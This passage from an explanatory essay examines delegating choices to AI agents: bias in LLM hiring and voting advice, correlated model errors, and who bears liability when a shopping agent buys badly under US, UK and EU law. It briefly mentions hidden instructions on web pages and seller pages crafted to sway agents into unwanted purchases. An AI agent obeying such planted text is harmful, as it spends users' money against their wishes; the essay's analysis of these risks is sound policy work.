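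Applicants bore much of the burden. Three-quarters of those whom the company invited never completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. In the first experiment, the 1,108 people who completed it spent roughly 550 to 740 hours in total, for four advertised positions. Aka and colleagues also cite a trial in which a compulsory AI interview cut the number of people who continued their application by about 53%, with the strongest effect on women and the best-qualified applicants. This seems hard to reconcile with the 78% who chose the AI in the Philippines. Perhaps people mind an AI interview less when it replaces a human one than when it is an extra step.

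A company could instead let the model choose whom to call back. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for real job advertisements. The applications in each pair differed only in the name. The table shows the gap in callback rates in percentage points, and a positive number means White or male names got more callbacks.

| Chooser | White minus Black | Male minus female |
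|---|---|---|
| Human employers, in an earlier field experiment | 1.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

The oldest model discriminated against Black applicants slightly more than human employers had. No model from 2024 or later did so significantly, and many showed gaps in the opposite direction, of up to 3.01 points for race. The two gaps for GPT-5.4-mini were indistinguishable from zero, so it was fairer than the employers on this test.

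Both applicants in each pair were equally qualified, so the study does not test whether models can identify the better one, and an unbiased model can still choose badly. The models also had to answer with a single word, which is not how a careful company would use them. The study does establish that the direction of the bias depends on the model, so here too an audit covers only the version tested.

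Applicants seem to value a human check even when a model decides fairly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which people reacted better to a company when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. It also describes experiments in which human checkpoints reduced unsupported claims in CVs but left some subtle errors.

### Voting advice

A voter who asks an agent which party to support and does as it recommends comes close to delegating the choice, even though the voter can't legally send the agent to the polling station.

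Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They told Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them, and asked which party the person should vote for. They then scored how well a party j matched a voter:

match(j) = −(w₁ · |x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂ · |x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + w₃ · |x₃ − z₃ⱼ|)

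Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to political scientists, both on a scale from 1 to 11, and w is the issue's importance from 1 to 5. A voter at 9 on immigration who considers it extremely important loses 5 × 2 = 10 points with a party at 7 and none with a party at 9.

In just over 50% of cases, Gemini recommended a party that matched the person better than the one they had voted for. In about 12% it recommended a worse match, and in most of the rest it recommended the same party. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to the party on an issue of maximum importance. People who needed more help with this difficult decision benefited more. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

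Gemini did better than people by this measure, but the measure is biased in its favour because voters also consider a candidate's competence, a party's record and dozens of other issues. Someone who voted for those reasons did not make a mistake. By a stricter comparison, Gemini did not pick the party that matched best on the same three issues for 32% of voters.

Those misses were skewed toward the far-right AfD. Gemini recommended it to 29% of voters, while the formula would have recommended it to about 19%, and just under 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was another party on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the model's training data, but they can't confirm this.

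Other chatbots have also tended to favour a few parties. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Euronews, 2025). Because every party had the same number of profiles, an accurate tool would have recommended them about equally often. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots almost never recommended some smaller parties, even for profiles that matched them exactly.

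Factual mistakes add to the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. Ordinary voting-advice websites are the more relevant alternative. They match people with parties using a published formula that anyone can inspect. They offer much of the same help as chatbots, but mostly attract people who already follow politics.

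### What the cost rule leaves out

Under the cost rule, voters should delegate their votes entirely. Working out the parties' positions takes hours, while a single vote almost never changes the result, so a mistake does the voter practically no harm. This conclusion is clearly wrong, because the rule includes only one person's losses and assumes that each voter's mistakes are independent of everyone else's.

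If a million German voters followed Gemini's advice and it behaved as in the study, the AfD would get about 100,000 more of their votes than under the formula. As in shopping, errors from one widely used model all push in the same direction, so they can decide an election even though no individual has lost anything noticeable.

Correlated errors also weaken reviews. In the insurance example, the review was assumed to catch 90% of mistakes, but a second copy of the same model may well misread the plan in the same way as the first. A person, a different model or a simple program that checks the premium and the list of covered doctors is more likely to make different mistakes.

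The rule also leaves out harm to others. An employer who applies it would count the recruiters' time and the cost of a bad hire, but not the income that a wrongly rejected applicant loses or the hours that hundreds of people spend talking to an AI interviewer. A patient loses little if an assistant favours the doctor at the top of the list over an equally good one at the bottom, but the second doctor loses patients. Delegation can benefit the person who delegates and still be harmful overall, and in these fields the people harmed usually had no say in it. The law determines who has to compensate them, which affects how much delegation costs the person who chose it.

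The rule also uses averages. It treats a 10% chance of losing $3,000 as a $300 loss for everyone, but losing $3,000 could leave a poor family unable to pay the rent, while a wealthy one could absorb it. Someone without savings should therefore require a much lower error rate, or a review, even if delegating is better on average. The error rate can also be higher than average for women, people who write vague prompts or anyone with unusual needs. Some harms of delegating, such as losing a chance to form one's own preferences, may be impossible to value sensibly in money.

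The error rate, p, is the hardest number to obtain. Someone who orders paper every month from an agent with a 10% error rate has a 52% chance of seeing a mistake within seven months (1 − 0.9⁷), and will recognise it when the wrong paper arrives. Someone who has the agent pick an insurance plan once a year would need seven years to reach the same chance, and might never find out that a better plan existed. By then the operator would have replaced the model many times, so anything the user had learned about its error rate would no longer apply.

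## Who is responsible when an agent chooses badly?

Suppose someone in Ohio asks an agent for a reliable work laptop under $1,000 and mentions that they carry it on the train every day. The agent buys a $649 laptop that weighs 2.3 kg, which is heavy for a daily commute. The seller described it accurately, the payment went through and the laptop works. The purchase involved the user, the agent's operator, the seller and a payment firm, but under current rules the user will probably bear the loss unless the seller accepts returns.

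Who is responsible depends on what caused the mistake. The table gives the likely result in the United States for a few versions of the same purchase.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The seller gave a false weight | Seller | Little |
| The agent ignored the train journey | User | Whether the operator owes anything |
| The operator secretly favoured a sponsor | Operator, if someone can prove it | How a user would get the proof |
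| The agent bought two laptops instead of one | User, at least at first | Whether the second payment was authorised |
| A criminal took over the agent | Disputed between user and bank | Whether giving an agent access removes the usual protection |

### The seller

The contract with the shop is usually binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. A purchase the user requested easily meets this condition, but it's less clear that an unwanted purchase caused by a hidden instruction on a web page does.

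The Uniform Act lets people undo some errors, but only those they make themselves when dealing with another party's program. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's order system may be able to cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. A buyer whose own agent mistakenly orders 11 has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which generally helps only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

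It's hard to say what a seller "knew" when its side of the sale was also automatic. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer of the winning side knew, and upheld the trades. This test works for a program with fixed rules, but a language model may accept an odd order for reasons that no programmer considered, so there may be nobody whose knowledge a court could examine.

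A buyer in the UK or EU would have a much easier time than the buyer in Ohio, because the law there gives consumers 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason. They can return a laptop for being too heavy, though they may have to pay the postage. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or goods made to order, which are among the worst things for an agent to get wrong.

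An agent could also strengthen a British buyer's legal position. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must be fit for any particular purpose that the buyer made known to the seller, unless the buyer didn't rely on the seller's skill or it was unreasonable to do so. Someone who just clicks "buy" doesn't state a purpose, but if an agent tells the shop's assistant that a laptop "must run two external monitors", the buyer may be able to reject one that can't. This is a reason to let the agent tell the shop more, although the user gives up some privacy.

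Sellers are responsible for their own agents too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### The operator

The operator has the most control over whether an agent misreads a request, but a claim against it is the least certain to succeed. In the United States, consumer software terms often limit the company's liability, and negligence law often doesn't compensate people who have only lost money. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a policy brief that found that no case law determines whether the model's provider, the company that deploys the agent or the user is responsible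 for harm. The provider and the deployer can be different companies, since a shopping service may run on another company's model.

UK law gives a paying user stronger grounds for a claim. A company that sells a service to consumers must provide it with reasonable care and skill, and can't use its terms to escape that duty. But reasonable care doesn't guarantee a good result, since even a carefully built agent can buy the wrong laptop. A user would have a fairly strong case if they had written "under 1.5 kg" and the agent ignored it, and a weak one if they had never mentioned weight. The train journey example falls in between, because the user supplied the relevant fact but left the agent to work out why it mattered.

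The European Union has extended product liability to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People will have to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data. They don't cover pure financial loss, so someone could claim if a defect caused an agent to destroy their files, but not if the agent bought them an unsuitable laptop. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but according to AIhub it has been withdrawn.

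### The payment firm

Payment law mainly protects people from payments they did not authorise, and most bad purchases by an agent count as authorised. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For bank transfers and debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets a limit that starts at $50 and rises if the customer is slow to report the problem.

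Regulation E, which implements that Act, makes an exception when a customer gives someone else the means of access to an account. That person's payments don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Backbase's *AI in banking* gives the example of a man who hands a friend his card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the man can't ask the bank to reimburse him.

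It is unclear whether this exception covers a shopping agent. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes a program but could include the company that runs it. A white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarised in Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots*, warns that the limits on customers' liability may not cover mistakes made by their agents.

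In November 2026 several large US banks tried to use their terms to settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. Citi changed its user agreement to warn customers against using outside agents on its website and app, and to say that customers are responsible for what such agents do for them, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi treats everything an agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave it access, and holds the customer responsible even for losses from hacking. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also acted. Wells Fargo followed on 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

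A bank's terms can't remove the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which makes any waiver of them void. The official interpretation of Regulation E also prohibits a bank from increasing customers' liability because they were careless, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. So the clause on hacking looks vulnerable to challenge, because a thief who steals a password from an agent isn't someone the customer gave it to. The clause on mistakes is easier to defend, because the customer chose to give the agent access.

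California has started to examine whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation. Until a court or regulator decides, customers who read the new terms may not ask for a refund they are entitled to.

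The banks have a reasonable argument, since they did not build the agent and may see what it spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this gap at a conference described in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). But banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost the banks money.

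Albu also reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though some services can still read account data. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. It believes a person should approve money leaving an account.

American Express, by contrast, has extended its purchase protection to transactions by agents. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, cardholders enrol, set spending limits and preferred merchants in the company's app, and state their intent in a structured form. The company can then compare a purchase with the customer's instruction, which a bank can't do when an agent logs in with the customer's password. This suggests that payment firms can afford to cover agents' mistakes if they know what the agent was supposed to do.

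The new bank terms mostly concern agents that access a bank account. A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet falls under the ordinary card rules, but the approval step makes a wrong purchase harder to dispute. Someone who confirmed the order with a fingerprint will struggle to argue that they did not authorise it, even if they never read the item's weight.

### How UK regulators apply existing law

The United Kingdom has given businesses unusually direct guidance. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, along with *Agentic AI and consumers*, a report on how agents could affect shoppers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine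 of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

The guidance explains how the CMA thinks existing duties apply, such as the duties not to mislead customers and to respect their cancellation rights. It does not create new law. The CMA expects businesses to train and test their agents with these duties in mind, have people check the agents' decisions regularly, and fix problems quickly. A business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

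Most of the CMA's examples are agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as one that processes refunds. In the example closest to a shopping assistant, a comparison service uses an agent to ask people what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers, and the results should match the customer's criteria.

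If courts accept this reading, the operator of a user-side agent can't blame the model. The operator would also have to tell people that the agent could not search Amazon, or that a shop pays commission. But the CMA's main concern is an agent that repeatedly recommends deals that don't match what the user wants. Choosing one heavy laptop might be an isolated error in a system the operator monitors properly, in which case the buyer would still need a claim of their own.

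On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through the DRCF, the forum in which the four cooperate. The statement sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents and how the regulators will work together. Loosemore (2026), a British writer on digital government, reads it in the blog post *Latest Agentic Score* as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, and especially to the companies that offer them to consumers.

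In November the regulators went further, writing to ministers to set out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore). A week later the Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

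Four regulators are involved because a single agent can fall under all of their rules. An agent that reads messages, compares loans and recommends one handles personal data, gives something like financial guidance and affects competition between lenders. dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which summarises an earlier paper by the regulators, concludes that such overlaps expose gaps in rules written for separate sectors. A user with a complaint may also not know which regulator to contact.

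Loosemore's main criticism is of the government. Agents will use public services as well as shops, and a mistaken benefits claim is harder to correct than a mistaken laptop purchase. But no senior figure had published a position on how the government would respond.

### When software does the reading

Much of consumer law works by requiring sellers to inform buyers. In the EU and the UK, an online shop must prominently display the price and the product's main features just before the buyer orders, and label the order button to make clear that clicking it means agreeing to pay. Regulators usually judge whether a sales practice is unfair by how it would affect an average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant.

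When an agent places the order, the shop can satisfy these rules without the buyer learning anything. The agent reads that the laptop weighs 2.3 kg or that the sale is final, but may leave this out of its summary. The average consumer's reactions are also a poor guide to an agent's. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, claims about other customers misled GPT-5 far more often than they misled people. A regulator considering only the effect on people might decide that such claims do little harm.

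The mismatch can also help consumers. Hardly anyone reads forty pages of terms before buying a laptop, but an agent can read them in seconds and reject a shop that charges for returns. Disclosure might then start to work as legislators intended, if the agent looks for the right things and reports them.

Others think that existing law is sufficient. A shop that lies to a buyer's human assistant can't avoid liability by arguing that it never lied to the buyer, and the same reasoning could cover software. The CMA takes this approach when it applies the same rules to human and AI agents. According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses have asked UK regulators to focus on what a system does and how autonomous it is, rather than write separate rules for "agentic" and "non-agentic" tools. There is no agreed definition of "agentic", so a law that depends on the term could be out of date within a year.

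This view seems right about lies and hidden charges. It is less convincing when a seller makes only true claims but arranges them to suit a particular model, as with the reworded mousepad title in the ACES experiments. It's unclear whether that is unfair or just good marketing.

Treating the agent like a human assistant also has a drawback for buyers. In agency law, telling someone's agent a relevant fact usually counts as telling the person. If that applied to software, the user would count as informed once a shop told the agent "no refunds", and would bear the loss if the agent didn't pass the warning on. This rule would reasonably protect honest shops, but it would make the operator's liability to the user more important.

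### European rules for recommenders and sales tactics

The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria for their recommendations and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways to rank items, people must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 applies to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict someone's preferences or behaviour.

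These rules help less with delegated choices than their wording suggests. A platform has to explain how its recommender works in general, but not why an agent bought a particular laptop. The Act also defines a recommender as a system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its own interface. This covers a large shop's product ranking and Instagram's feed, but it's less clear that it covers an assistant that collects lists from several shops for one person.

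Agents could make the option without profiling more useful, though. A person who turns off profiling on a shopping site usually gets less relevant results. A user-side agent could request the unprofiled list and personalise it with information the shop never receives.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article. Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that other consumer law covers. The new ban would apply to every trader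 with an online interface.

An operator that sells an agent to consumers is such a trader, so the ban should cover an approval screen that hides a commission or makes the option to refuse hard to find. A shop whose pages manipulate agents is a harder case, because the pages may not deceive any consumer, since no consumer sees them. The shop could still be liable for distorting consumers' economic behaviour, because consumers end up paying for something they would not otherwise have bought. Courts would have to decide whether what an agent does for a consumer counts as the consumer's own behaviour.

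Another clause, Article 13, would ban personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It would therefore not protect an ordinary adult whose agent reveals how much they would pay, as the agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment did. The proposal defines vulnerability by the consumer's own circumstances, such as age, disability or credulity, so it doesn't clearly cover a sensible adult whose agent is easily misled.

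Supporters can point to enforcement, since one regulation would replace 27 national versions of the current unfair-practices rules, and the Commission could investigate some widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It could also add to a list of banned designs without a new law, which would be useful if sellers keep finding new ways to influence models. The blog welcomes the general ban on deceptive design but objects that businesses would get only 12 months to redesign their interfaces. It also says that the limits on advertising and pricing are narrower than the headlines suggest, and that the Commission's power to extend the list raises a constitutional question about how much law it may make alone.

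### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent needs access to a shop before it can buy anything, and companies disagree about who can grant that access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the user and should have the same access. Amazon argued that its customers could not give a company permission that Amazon had refused.

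The dispute depended on computer-access law, which legislators wrote mainly to stop hackers. Amazon had a plausible case because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that decision, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states (the Ninth Circuit) ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop.

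In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. In August the Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its computer-access claim, and in September it refused to reconsider. Courts normally grant a preliminary injunction only to a party that is likely to win, so the August decision removed a necessary basis for the order.

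The decision makes it less likely that a shop in those western states can treat a user's agent as an intruder just because it objects to the agent. This matters beyond Amazon because companies that fear computer-access claims might otherwise send their agents only to shops that invite them, and users would get recommendations from fewer shops.

But the decision is preliminary and addresses only Amazon's chances of winning on one claim. Courts elsewhere in the country may disagree. A shop can still try to use technical measures to block agents, and may be able to close the account of a customer who breaks its terms by using one. Comet runs on the user's own computer, whereas the browser that a ChatGPT dot uses runs on OpenAI's machines, and a court might consider that difference important.

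The case also doesn't settle who pays for a bad purchase. If anything, it makes the question more pressing, because agents may now shop at sites that never agreed to deal with them and have no refund arrangement with the agents' operators.

### Who should pay?

Economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose an agent gets 10% of purchases wrong and each mistake costs $100, an average of $10 per purchase. An extra check that costs the operator $2 per purchase and halves the mistakes is worth making, because it saves an average of $5. But if users bear the losses and can't tell which agents are more reliable, the operator gains $2 per purchase by skipping the check. If the operator had to pay for mistakes, it would make the check, because its average cost per purchase would fall from $10 to $7.

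This is a good argument against placing every loss on users, as the banks' new terms do, but it doesn't show that the operator should always pay. Users can prevent some mistakes more easily than the operator can, by taking five seconds to type "under 1.5 kg", and they would have less reason to do so if the operator always covered the loss. Anyone who regretted a purchase could also claim that the agent had misunderstood them. And operators would pass the cost on to their users, so careful users would pay for careless ones.

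interface, a European policy organisation, proposes shifting responsibility to developers as agents gain autonomy and users lose control. Its model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which liability moves from the person in the car to the company behind the software once the car drives itself. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Everyone can agree that a car should not have hit a wall, while a heavy laptop is a mistake only for someone who wanted a light one.

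American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports on a survey by the security company Darwinium that asked who should be liable when an agent's purchase or account action goes wrong. The largest share of respondents, 39%, chose the AI company, while 20% chose the user, 14% chose the merchant and 15% said it should depend on the scenario.

A workable compromise would tie responsibility to what the user wrote. If the agent broke a stated limit on weight, price or quantity, the operator would refund the loss without the user having to prove carelessness. If the user never stated the condition, the user would bear the loss, apart from any right to return the product. Operators would have a reason to ask better questions only if failing to ask an obvious one also counted against them. The rule would also require an accurate log of the request, which the operator normally holds.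 The hardest disputes would be about stated conditions such as "reliable", which the agent might follow in a different sense from the one the user meant.
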